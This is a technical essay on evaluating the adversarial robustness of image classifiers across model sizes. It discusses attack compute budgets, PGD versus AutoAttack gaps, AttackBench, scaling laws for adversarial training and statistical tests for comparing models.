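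Giving every model the same attack computation suits claims about how much computation an attacker needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in a study of language models. Computer security has long rated systems by their work factor, the computation an adversary needs to break them, and a system can be safe in practice if its work factor is high enough. The paper argues that a fixed number of attempts hides the work factor, because one attempt may take far more computation than another.

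The argument is sound, but it is weaker for image classifiers. Forty steps on ViT-L/16 take 4.9 trillion FLOPs, or about 10 trillion operations if we count multiplications and additions separately. A processor that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would finish in a tenth of a second. Needing four times as much computation would not deter anyone who wanted to fool a classifier with a single picture. It would matter more to someone attacking millions of images, or to a developer who has to attack every training image in every epoch.

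Giving every model the same number of attack steps is mostly a convenience. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses 20 steps as a compromise between attack strength and computation. Its step size is a quarter of the perturbation budget, which lets pixels move far enough in 20 steps, and it uses three random starts to measure robustness. These settings are sensible, but a reader can't tell from the step count whether the attack has converged on any particular model.

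Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 attack steps for CIFAR-10 networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and note that the resulting accuracies tend to be about 1% higher than under AutoAttack. If the gap is that small at every size, it would justify using the same number of steps for all the networks. However, they report only a general tendency, and comparing sizes requires knowing the gap at each size.

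### When expense passes for robustness

Suppose two networks are equally robust and equally easy to attack per step, but a pass through the larger one costs four times as much. After $T$ steps, each has an accuracy, in percent, of

$$A(T) = 40 + 40 \times 2^{-T/10}$$

Both start at 80% and approach 40%. With equal computation, the evaluator would measure:

| Steps on smaller network | Steps on larger network | Accuracy of smaller | Accuracy of larger | Apparent lead of larger |
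|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 18.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 42.5% | 60.0% | 17.5 points |
| 80 | 20 | 40.2% | 50.0% | 9.8 points |
| 160 | 40 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 2.5 points |
| 320 | 80 | 40.0% | 40.2% | 0.2 points |

The larger network leads only because each pass through it takes more computation, so a fixed budget allows fewer attack steps. Adding arithmetic that never affects a network's output could produce the same lead. The lead shrinks as the budget grows, so the evaluator can check for this effect by repeating the comparison with a larger budget.

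*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tests its CIFAR-10 defence first with roughly equal attack computation and then with stronger attacks. A backward pass through the defence takes 5.4 times as much computation as one through the adversarially trained networks used for comparison. To keep total computation roughly equal, the researchers gave the attack on their defence 800 backward passes and the attacks on the other networks 5,000. This alone would be a poor test of robustness, since the new defence faced far fewer passes. They then increased each attack setting in turn and found no significant further drop in accuracy. This second experiment does support a claim about robustness, although raising the settings one at a time could miss a stronger combination.

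Even on a single network, attacks that use the same amount of computation can differ in strength. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes an attack that skips some layers in some steps and reuses their earlier outputs, which leaves computation for more steps. With $T$ steps and $K$ layers there are $2^{TK}$ ways to choose what to skip, or $2^{960}$ for 40 steps on a 24-layer ViT-L, which is too many to try. Reusing old outputs also interrupts the gradient's path to the image, so the attack has to restore that path. An equal-compute result therefore applies to the particular attack used, and a more efficient attack could change it.

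### AttackBench and the fixed number of passes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive comparison of attacks under a common compute limit. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack can make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

The benchmark enforces the limit without changes to existing code by wrapping each model in a counter. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no more useful information. The benchmark also saves the best adversarial example found during the attack, because some implementations return only the last one.

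The score is based on the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy and $S_i$ the area under the curve that attack $i$ produces. Let $S_*$ be the area when each image gets the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and $\epsilon_0$ the radius at which that best curve reaches zero. Then

$$\text{optimality}_i = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - S_i}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - S_*}$$

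An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores zero. Attacks such as PGD, which work at one radius at a time, split the 2,000 passes among ten runs at different radii, so each run gets about 100 steps.

The results give little support to the idea that equal computation makes attacks equally strong:

- On ImageNet under $L_\infty$, one library's version of APGD averaged 97% and the original code 39.1%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the library used DLR. The two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not be the whole explanation.
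- On CIFAR-10 under $L_1$, APGD fell from 90.9% to 26% in a library that made five random starts instead of one. The additional starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller radii.
- Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack made two backward passes per step where one would do, so even a "step" of the same attack had no fixed cost.

No attack that ranked first used a fixed step size, but the advantage of adaptive steps was sometimes small. On ImageNet under $L_\infty$, the best attack, targeted APGD, reached 99.2%, and the fixed-step Basic Iterative Method reached 98%.

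The number of passes was also a poor guide to running time. On CIFAR-10, one library's PGD and another's Basic Iterative Method made almost the same number of passes, but the first took 282 seconds and the second took 692. With one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds. The slower library could not use a separate radius for each image in a batch, which probably explains the difference.

AttackBench limits the number of passes rather than FLOPs. This is reasonable for ranking attacks on one model, where every forward pass takes the same computation and a backward pass to the image takes about as much. Across models, it amounts to allowing equal steps rather than equal computation, because 2,000 passes through ViT-L/16 take four times as much computation as 2,000 through ViT-L/32. Attackers' computation can be compared by multiplying the recorded passes by each model's FLOPs per pass.

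### Plotting attack success against computation

Plotting attack success against computation avoids having to choose a single computation limit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) plots such curves for text models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added a short string to the text, so there was no pixel budget and the numbers do not carry over to images, but image studies also have to choose a unit for measuring computation.

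Howe and colleagues' conclusion about size depends on how they measured the attacker's effort. Larger Pythia models consistently took more steps to attack, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Larger models in both families always took more FLOPs to attack, but this would be true even if size did nothing for robustness because, as Howe and colleagues point out, the attacks have to run the model.

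They therefore divided the attack's FLOPs by the FLOPs of the model's original training. Larger models were still usually, but not always, more expensive to attack. For Pythia, this unit is close to a step count, because all the models trained on the same amount of text and both costs grow roughly in proportion to model size. The same cancellation would occur for two image classifiers that had each processed $M$ training images, counting repeats:

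$$\frac{\text{attack computation}}{\text{training computation}} \approx \frac{2FT}{3FM} = \frac{2T}{3M}$$

The computation per pass cancels when attack computation is divided by training computation, so equal steps can be read as giving each attacker the same fraction of the computation used to train the model. This makes equal steps a less arbitrary way to match computation, but it does not show that either attack has converged.

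Howe and colleagues also fitted a line to the success rate $s$ as a function of attack computation $C$:

$$\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s} = a\log_{10} C + b$$

If each step takes $c$ units of computation, then $C = cT$ and the right-hand side becomes $a\log_{10} T + (a\log_{10} c + b)$. Increasing $c$ moves the curve sideways but leaves the slope $a$ unchanged, so we can use $a$ to compare how quickly attacks improve regardless of the computation per step. But with a positive slope, the predicted success rate approaches 100% as computation grows. If an image classifier has no adversarial example within the budget for some images, its fit needs a ceiling below 100%.

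Much of an apparent size effect can come from the extra computation that each attack step takes on a larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the average computation at which a gradient-based attack first reached a 50% success rate, counting each attempt only until it succeeded. This rose twentyfold, from 20 trillion FLOPs for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to 400 trillion for one with 7 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and computation per step grows roughly in proportion, which accounts for most of the increase. The larger model was also harder to attack in the same number of steps. After ten steps on each, the attack had succeeded 99% of the time on the smaller model and 73% on the larger.

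For image classifiers, an evaluator can use the same attack runs to plot robust accuracy against both steps and FLOPs. Changing the unit stretches each model's curve horizontally but does not change the accuracy at which it levels off. If the larger model leads only before the FLOP curves level off, it takes more computation to attack. If it still leads after both curves level off, the lead does not come from the computation each pass requires, though a different attack might reduce it.

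## Measuring the effect of size within one family

Even after both attacks have converged, a larger network may be more robust than a smaller one for reasons other than size. ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50, for example, differ in their basic operations and often in their training data, as well as in parameter count. Comparing several sizes of one design removes most of these differences. DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B all have twelve layers, 16-pixel patches and attention heads of the same width, and the same team designed and trained them. If their robustness differs, size is a much more likely cause.

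### What still varies

Models within a family can grow in depth, in width or in both. The series of public models that Shao and colleagues tested grow in different ways:

| Series | Parameters (millions) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, S, B | 6, 22, 87 | Width doubles at each step |
| Swin-T, S | 28, 50 | Twelve more blocks, same width |
| Swin-S, B, L | 50, 88, 197 | Width grows by a third, then by half |
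| ViT-S/16, B/16, L/16 | 49, 87, 304 | Mostly depth at first, then depth and width |

Most of a transformer's parameters come from the term $12KD^2$, where $K$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the depth roughly doubles it. The ViT series scales least regularly. ViT-S/16 has eight layers and ViT-B/16 has twelve, all of the same nominal width. Eight layers the size of ViT-B/16's would need about 57 million parameters, more than ViT-S/16 has, so each of its layers must also have fewer parameters.

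Larger transformers also need more data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that, when trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 classifies 76.5% of unaltered images correctly and the smaller ViT-B/16 77.9%. After pre-training on 300 million images, the larger model is more accurate, at 87.1% compared with 84.1%. Comparing models of different sizes trained on ImageNet alone therefore mixes the effect of size with that of a data shortage that worsens as the models grow.

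A regularization strength that suits a small model may let a large one overfit. Using one training recipe for every size can therefore favour the size it was tuned for, but tuning each size separately means the models differ in training as well as size.

### Four series under PGD-40 and AutoAttack

Shao and colleagues attacked all of these undefended models at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.001. They also tested distilled versions of DeiT. The accuracies are in percent and the gaps in percentage points:

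| Model | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.3 | 36.8 | 23.4 | 13.4 |
| DeiT-S | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| Distilled DeiT-Ti | 74.4 | 40.6 | 31.1 | 9.5 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 79.3 | 52.4 | 43.1 | 9.3 |
| Distilled DeiT-B | 81.8 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 12.9 |
| Swin-T | 78.8 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 26.7 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 32.1 |
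| Swin-B | 82.3 | 38.8 | 2.4 | 36.4 |
| Swin-L | 84.2 | 38.7 | 4.3 | 34.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 8.5 |

Under PGD-40, DeiT-B is 9.8 points more robust than DeiT-Ti. Under AutoAttack that lead disappears and DeiT-B is 3.0 points behind. The apparent effect of size under PGD is the effect under AutoAttack plus the change in the gap between the two attacks:

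$$9.8 = -3.0 + 12.8$$

The whole apparent benefit of going from tiny to base came from PGD missing more adversarial examples on the larger model.

With 1,000 images per score, the 3-point difference between DeiT-B and DeiT-Ti under AutoAttack could be sampling noise, so these scores alone do not show that DeiT-B is less robust. But DeiT-B has 9 points higher clean accuracy, and under attack it still correctly classifies about 25% of the images it got right without the attack, compared with about 32% for DeiT-Ti. The 9.8-point drop from DeiT-S to DeiT-B under AutoAttack is far too large to be sampling noise.

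The drop in robustness from DeiT-S to the wider DeiT-B depends on how the models were trained, so it does not show that width itself makes DeiT fragile. The distilled models have the same three sizes and almost the same architecture, but distilled DeiT-B is about as robust as distilled DeiT-S and 11.6 points more robust than distilled DeiT-Ti. At the base size, the distilled model is 22.3 points more robust than the ordinary one.

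Depth and width affect robustness differently in the Swin series. Tripling the length of the third stage, from Swin-T to Swin-S, raises accuracy by 6.5 points under PGD but by only 1.1 under AutoAttack, which is within sampling noise. Widening the network, from Swin-S to Swin-B, lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 5.5 points. Swin-L scores slightly higher than Swin-B, but all four AutoAttack scores are so close to zero that a smaller radius would measure the differences better.

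In the original ViT series, the middle-sized model, ViT-B/16, is the least robust under both attacks. Shao and colleagues cite the greater robustness of the smaller ViT-S/16 as evidence that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. But ViT-B/16 also has the lowest clean accuracy of the three, which is unexpected for its size. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 84.0% for a ViT-B/16 with the same kind of pre-training, although at a higher image resolution. The ViT-B/16 in the table may be a poorly trained or badly matched copy, in which case its lower robustness is little evidence about the effect of size.

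In each series, the gap between PGD-40 and AutoAttack is wider for the largest model than for the smallest. The increase is 12.8 points for DeiT, 7.7 for Swin, 3.4 for distilled DeiT and 1.2 for ViT, but the gap grows at every step only in the ordinary DeiT series. This pattern comes from one study with one set of PGD settings, so it may not hold generally. It is still a good reason to check the attack separately at each size, because the gap can create or hide a size trend.

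Shao and colleagues also compare two sizes of T2T-ViT, a transformer that merges neighbouring tokens before its main layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 12.9% for T2T-ViT-14 to 20.8% for T2T-ViT-24, which they attribute to a higher proportion of transformer blocks. The larger model does have ten more blocks, but its layers are also a third wider and it has almost three times as many parameters. Separating these explanations would require a third model with the extra blocks at the original width.

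### The trend depends on the pre-training data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger undefended models tended to be more robust. Their results also show how far this depends on the data. These are accuracies under eight-step PGD at a radius of one gray level, in percent, for three pre-training datasets:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | 300 million images |
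|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101×1 | 45 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50×3 | 207 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-101×3 | 401 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-152×4 | 965 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 16.0 | 24.7 | 17.6 |

Both width and depth seem to help the ResNets. Tripling the width of ResNet-101 raises accuracy in every column, and so does going from ResNet-50×3 to the deeper ResNet-101×3.

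For the ViTs, the effect of size changes sign as the training dataset grows. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 is 1.3 points less robust than ViT-B/16, a difference within sampling noise. It leads by 5.9 points after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and by 14.3 after pre-training on 300 million images. Much of this increase comes from ViT-B/16 becoming less robust. Both versions of ViT-B lose robustness as the dataset grows, although Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that pre-training on larger datasets improves adversarial robustness.

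They also report diminishing returns above about 300 million parameters for the models with the most pre-training data. They base this on the four models in the last column that exceed this size, which all score between 17.6% and 19.7%. The largest ResNet scores 1.6 points lower than the second largest, about the difference that sampling noise could produce. Under the weaker FGSM attack, the largest scores 3.9 points higher than the second largest (52.7% versus 48.8%), so an evaluator who used only FGSM might have concluded that robustness was still increasing with size.

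The study didn't use AutoAttack, and its budget of about 0.0039 may be too large for a fair test of size. In tests by Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack left every undefended model with less than 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.003 and at most 1% at 0.005, apart from two ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimization. The two studies' models are not identical, but a converged attack would probably remove most of the 5 to 25% accuracy that the ViTs in the size comparison kept, and perhaps most of the apparent effect of size.

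### Why a mixed collection of models can't settle the question

Researchers sometimes look for an effect of size by plotting robustness against parameter count for whatever models are available. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reports no correlation between the two among models trained on ImageNet. But the measure of robustness was not accuracy under attack. Luo used a "spectral robustness score", computed as follows:

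1. Split each image's frequencies into eight bands, from coarse patterns to fine detail.
2. Run the model on images that contain only some of the bands, for all 256 combinations.
3. Give each band an importance equal to its average contribution when added to the others (its Shapley value).
4. Add up the importances with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.75² and so on, so that coarse patterns count most, and compare the total with that of a model that uses every band equally.

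The score is based on the assumption that robust models rely more on coarse patterns. To support this, Luo shows that the score correlates with how much FGSM and PGD change a model's predicted probabilities. The attack budgets were 0.1 to 0.2, or about 26 to 51 gray levels, far more than is needed to reduce undefended models' accuracy to zero. Luo also chose the weight of 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so that correlation is not independent support.

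The experiment used 200 images and models from many families, including AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and Swin. Luo also reports the result inconsistently, saying in the text that parameter count plays no role but in the figure caption that it does. The finding is therefore weak evidence about size, and no evidence about how size affects accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

Comparing models from different families can hide an effect of size, even with a sound measure of robustness. In the CIFAR-10 study by Liu and colleagues, a DenseNet with 1.1 million parameters kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a WideResNet with 56 million kept 44.1% after the same adversarial training. Liu and colleagues conclude that size matters relatively little for robustness across different kinds of attack. But they tested each architecture at only one size, so their results can't show whether a larger DenseNet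 would be more robust. Robustness could rise with size within every family and still have no overall correlation with size if the largest models came from the least robust families.

### Why adversarial training may need larger networks

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one, because it has to put every permitted version of each training image on the right side of a boundary, not just the image itself.

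For example, suppose images have two pixel values (on an arbitrary scale), class A contains the points (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B contains (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.6 lets an attacker move each point anywhere within a square 1.2 wide, centered on that point. Class A's squares reach up to 0.6, and class B's square reaches down to 0.4. Any straight line above both of class A's squares is also above 0.6 halfway between them, so part of class B's square lies below it. A linear classifier therefore cannot separate the squares, but a bent boundary can, because they do not overlap.

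In experiments on small images, Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks became more robust under adversarial training, while very small ones could fail to learn a useful classifier. The networks were CNNs, and the experiments predate AutoAttack. More recent work compares transformers of different sizes on ImageNet.

In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) collect AutoAttack scores for ViT-S (22 million parameters) and ViT-B (87 million) on 5,000 images, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table below pairs the two sizes by training recipe and gives accuracies in percent. Its last two columns show the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. Some of the models come from EasyRobust, a software library for adversarial training, and others from Singh and colleagues or another research group. Xu and colleagues trained the last two pairs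 with their own method, MIMIR. Before the usual adversarial training, MIMIR hides 75% of each image's patches, attacks the rest and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image.

| Recipe | ViT-S | ViT-B | Gain in points | ViT-S share | ViT-B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRobust, three-step PGD, 120 epochs | 39.2 | 43.0 | 3.8 | 59 | 61 |
| Another group, three-step PGD, 300 epochs | 43.7 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 62 | 67 |
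| Singh and colleagues, two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 44.0 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 64 | 68 |
| MIMIR, three-step PGD, 300 epochs | 45.9 | 53.8 | 7.9 | 64 | 70 |
| MIMIR, two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 46.1 | 54.3 | 8.2 | 65 | 71 |

ViT-B is more robust under every recipe, and all the gains are much larger than sampling noise. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain them either. When Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S three times, its accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points.

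The larger model also correctly classifies under attack a larger share of the images that it initially gets right, so its higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain. This is expected from the capacity argument, but without adversarial training the share fell from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-B. With the EasyRobust recipe, the shares are nearly the same and most of the gain comes from clean accuracy.

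Going from ViT-S to ViT-B improves robustness twice as much under the best training recipe as under the weakest. Training can also matter more than size. Xu and colleagues raised a ViT-S's robust accuracy from 31.4% to 46.1% through pre-training, a stronger training attack and more epochs, which made it more robust than EasyRobust's ViT-B.

A convolutional stem does not seem to change how much the ViT gains from size. Among Singh and colleagues' models with such a stem, the ViT rises from 48.1% for ViT-S to 54.7% for ViT-B, and ConvNeXt rises from 49.5% for size T to 56.1% for size B, a gain of 6.6 points in both cases. ConvNeXt's parameter count triples between these sizes while the ViT's quadruples, but that difference is too small to show that either family makes better use of size.

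### When the training attack is too weak for the larger model

Training models of every size against the same attack can understate how robust the larger ones can be. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes this problem in XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of patches. After training against a one-step attack, the large XCiT-L12 was less robust than the medium XCiT-M12 under APGD. When the researchers trained XCiT-L12 against a two-step attack, it reached 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and overtook the medium model.

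A model can learn to resist one-step attacks without learning to resist longer ones. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a ViT-S adversarially trained with one-step attacks scored 19.3% under AutoAttack, and adding a second step to the training attack raised this to 36.9%. If larger models are more prone to this failure, a series trained with one-step attacks will understate the benefit of size. The XCiT result is consistent with that, but it compares only two models.

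A larger model may gain little robustness even when training uses several steps. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* also cites EasyRobust's Swin-S and Swin-B, which score 46.8% and 47.4% under AutoAttack. The difference is within sampling noise, even though Swin-B has three quarters more parameters.

### Separating size from data and training computation

A larger model usually takes more computation to train. If both models are trained on the same images for the same number of epochs, ViT-B uses almost four times as much computation as ViT-S. The larger model's lead could then come from the extra computation as well as the extra parameters.

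Bartoldson and colleagues studied this with CNNs on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images. With few exceptions, each model saw each image only once. They then fitted formulas for the loss after adversarial training. For generated images of perfect quality, one of them is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E$$

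where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants to be fitted. Training takes about

$$C \approx 7{,}822\,ND$$

operations. The factor is so large because adversarial training needs many passes per image and a convolution uses each parameter at many positions.

With a fixed number of images, a larger $N$ always lowers the predicted loss. With fixed computation, a larger $N$ means fewer images, so the loss falls at first and then rises. The following example uses invented values. It begins with a model for which $A/N^a$ and $B/D^b$ are both 1, sets both exponents to 0.2 and leaves out $E$:

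| Parameters | Training images | Training computation | Loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 2.00 |
| 4× | 1× | 4× | 1.76 |
| 4× | ¼× | 1× | 2.08 |
| 1× | 4× | 4× | 1.76 |
| 2× | 2× | 4× | 1.74 |

Quadrupling the parameters improves robustness if the number of images is held fixed, but reduces it if the total computation is held fixed. Two researchers could therefore correctly measure opposite effects of size on the same networks.

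Bartoldson and colleagues found a case of a model that was too large for its training budget. The previous record holder on CIFAR-10 had 267 million parameters and an accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the same training computation, they trained a model with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. The smaller network was also deeper and half as wide, so its shape may have contributed to the gain. With more computation, a larger WideResNet trained on 500 million images reached 73.7%.

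The best balance between model size and number of images depends on the quality of the generated images. According to one fit, with ten times as much computation, the best choice is 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many images if the images are poor, or 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images if they are good. Poor images are less useful, so it makes sense to use more of the computation for a larger model.

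On ImageNet, the larger ViT seems more robust even when training computation is similar. With MIMIR and two-step APGD, ViT-B reached 51.9% after 100 epochs of adversarial training, while ViT-S reached 46.1% after 300. ViT-B's adversarial training took about 1.3 times as much computation. The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because both models first went through 800 epochs of pre-training, which also takes more computation for ViT-B. But it suggests that ViT-S is smaller than the best size for this amount of training, whereas the old CIFAR-10 record holder was larger than the best size for its own.

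Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets become. This may be partly because some attacks make the images invalid. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed a different one. Near such a ceiling, robustness would stop rising with model size even if larger networks were still better at recognizing valid images. Present models are far below this ceiling, and the researchers estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

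Their formulas come from one family of CNNs on small images, and they name ViTs on ImageNet as a case still to be tested.

### Reading size from the RobustBench entries

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks adversarially trained models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet it uses 5,000 images and a budget of 4/255. Xu and colleagues compare their models with leading RobustBench entries for several architectures (the rankings may have changed since). Where they trained two versions, the table gives the better one. The accuracies are in percent:

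| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | RobustBench entry | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | ≈ 22 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ≈ 29 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | ≈ 87 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

The two columns never differ by more than half a point, while each step up in size adds at least 3 points, so the benefit of size holds under both training methods for these architectures. MIMIR's Swin-L scored 3.8 points higher than its Swin-B, although it had 100 epochs of adversarial training and Swin-B had 150.

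Swin-L has the highest score, but the table contains no CNN of similar size, so its score does not show that transformers are more robust than CNNs. A ConvNeXt-L trained the same way would be the natural comparison.

Some models also train on far more data. AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on web-scale datasets, produced a ViT-B that kept 53.0% accuracy under PGD-20. MIMIR's best ViT-B, trained only on ImageNet, kept 54.3% under the stronger AutoAttack. AdvXL's model was not more robust at this size despite the additional data, but the two training methods differ too much to isolate the data's effect.

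## Reporting the result and judging a published comparison

Even if a transformer and a CNN match in size and training and the attack is equally strong on both, their scores can differ by a point or two by chance. The scores depend on which test images were sampled, the random points where the attack started, and the random weights from which the networks were trained. A good report lets readers judge how much each of these could have changed the result.

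### How much the test images matter

Suppose a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly under attack. The standard error of that score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured robust accuracy falls within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar images about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. At a robust accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 1.4 points on 1,000 images and 0.2 points on 50,000.

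If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Shao and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 images. Under PGD-40, DeiT-B leads DeiT-Ti by 9.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the lead is clear. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-B trails by 3.0 points with a standard error of about 1.85. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 6.6 points behind to 0.6 points ahead, so the scores are not enough to conclude that the ranking reverses.

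PGD-40 overstated DeiT-B's robustness more than DeiT-Ti's. If every image that survived AutoAttack also survived PGD-40, then 26.2% of the images survived PGD-40 but not AutoAttack on DeiT-B, compared with 13.4% on DeiT-Ti. The 12.8-point difference is about seven times its standard error.

Researchers sometimes run a slower attack on fewer images, which can make its result too imprecise to confirm the faster attack's result. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tests adversarially trained models with PGD-20 on 50,000 images and with another attack, MIG, on 1,600. At the smallest budget, DenseNet-121 leads ResNet-50 by 2.7 points under PGD-20, with a standard error of 0.3. Its lead under MIG is 1.8 points, but the standard error is also 1.8, so the MIG result is weak evidence of which CNN is more robust.

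### Testing both models on the same images

The formula for the difference ignores the fact that evaluators usually attack both models on the same images. An image that is easy to attack on one model is often easy to attack on the other, so part of the luck of the draw cancels out. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by using only the images on which the two outcomes differ. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only model B does. If the models are equally robust, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

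$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For equally robust models, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. (When there are few disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer.)

The counts below are invented, but both columns add up to the real AutoAttack scores of DeiT-Ti (23.4%) and DeiT-B (20.4%):

| Outcome under attack (invented counts) | Models fail on similar images | Models fail on mostly unrelated images |
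|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 180 | 50 |
| Only DeiT-Ti correct | 54 | 184 |
| Only DeiT-B correct | 24 | 154 |
| Neither correct | 742 | 612 |
| McNemar's statistic | 11.5 | 2.7 |

In the first column, the 3-point difference is strong evidence that DeiT-Ti is more robust on images like these, but in the second it could easily be due to chance. The difference passes the test if the models disagree on no more than 234 of the 1,000 images. Readers can't run the test because it needs results for individual images, and Shao and colleagues published only totals.

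Pairing also reduces computation. Near 50% accuracy, a one-point difference equals two standard errors if the evaluator attacks each model on a separate set of 20,000 images. If the evaluator uses the same images for both models and the results differ on a tenth of them, 4,000 images give the same precision.

Neither test corrects for comparing many models and then picking out the differences that look large. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a 5% test would flag about nine or ten of them even if all twenty models were equally robust. The evaluator should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing the scores.

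### Random starts and training runs

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) measures how much an attack's randomness affects a model's accuracy. The attack uses only the model's output, and the researchers ran it with three random seeds on eleven models. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 points for any one model and 0.3 points for the average over all eleven. A ranking of two individual models is therefore much more sensitive to the attack's seed than an average over many models.

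Restarting PGD from several random points makes the result depend less on chance. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with ones that use differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another. Its main results average attack success over several runs. As a check, it repeats PGD with three random starts per image. The attack succeeded more often, but the models with differential attention were still more vulnerable at small perturbations. The ranking therefore did not depend on a single random start, although any weakness of PGD itself would affect every start.

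Training also involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Someone choosing a model to deploy can ignore this and test the file they intend to use. A claim about an architecture needs several training runs of each network. If the standard deviations across $k$ runs are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the difference in average scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{k}}$$

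This doesn't include the sampling error from the test images, because every run faces the same ones.

Results for adversarially trained models can vary little between runs. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal numbers of training images per class. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Xu and colleagues found a similarly small spread for ViT-S.

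Other measures of robustness vary much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of images for which a proof rules out any adversarial example within a given distance. Across ten training seeds, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. For comparison, it cites a study of ordinary ResNet-50 training on ImageNet in which clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds.

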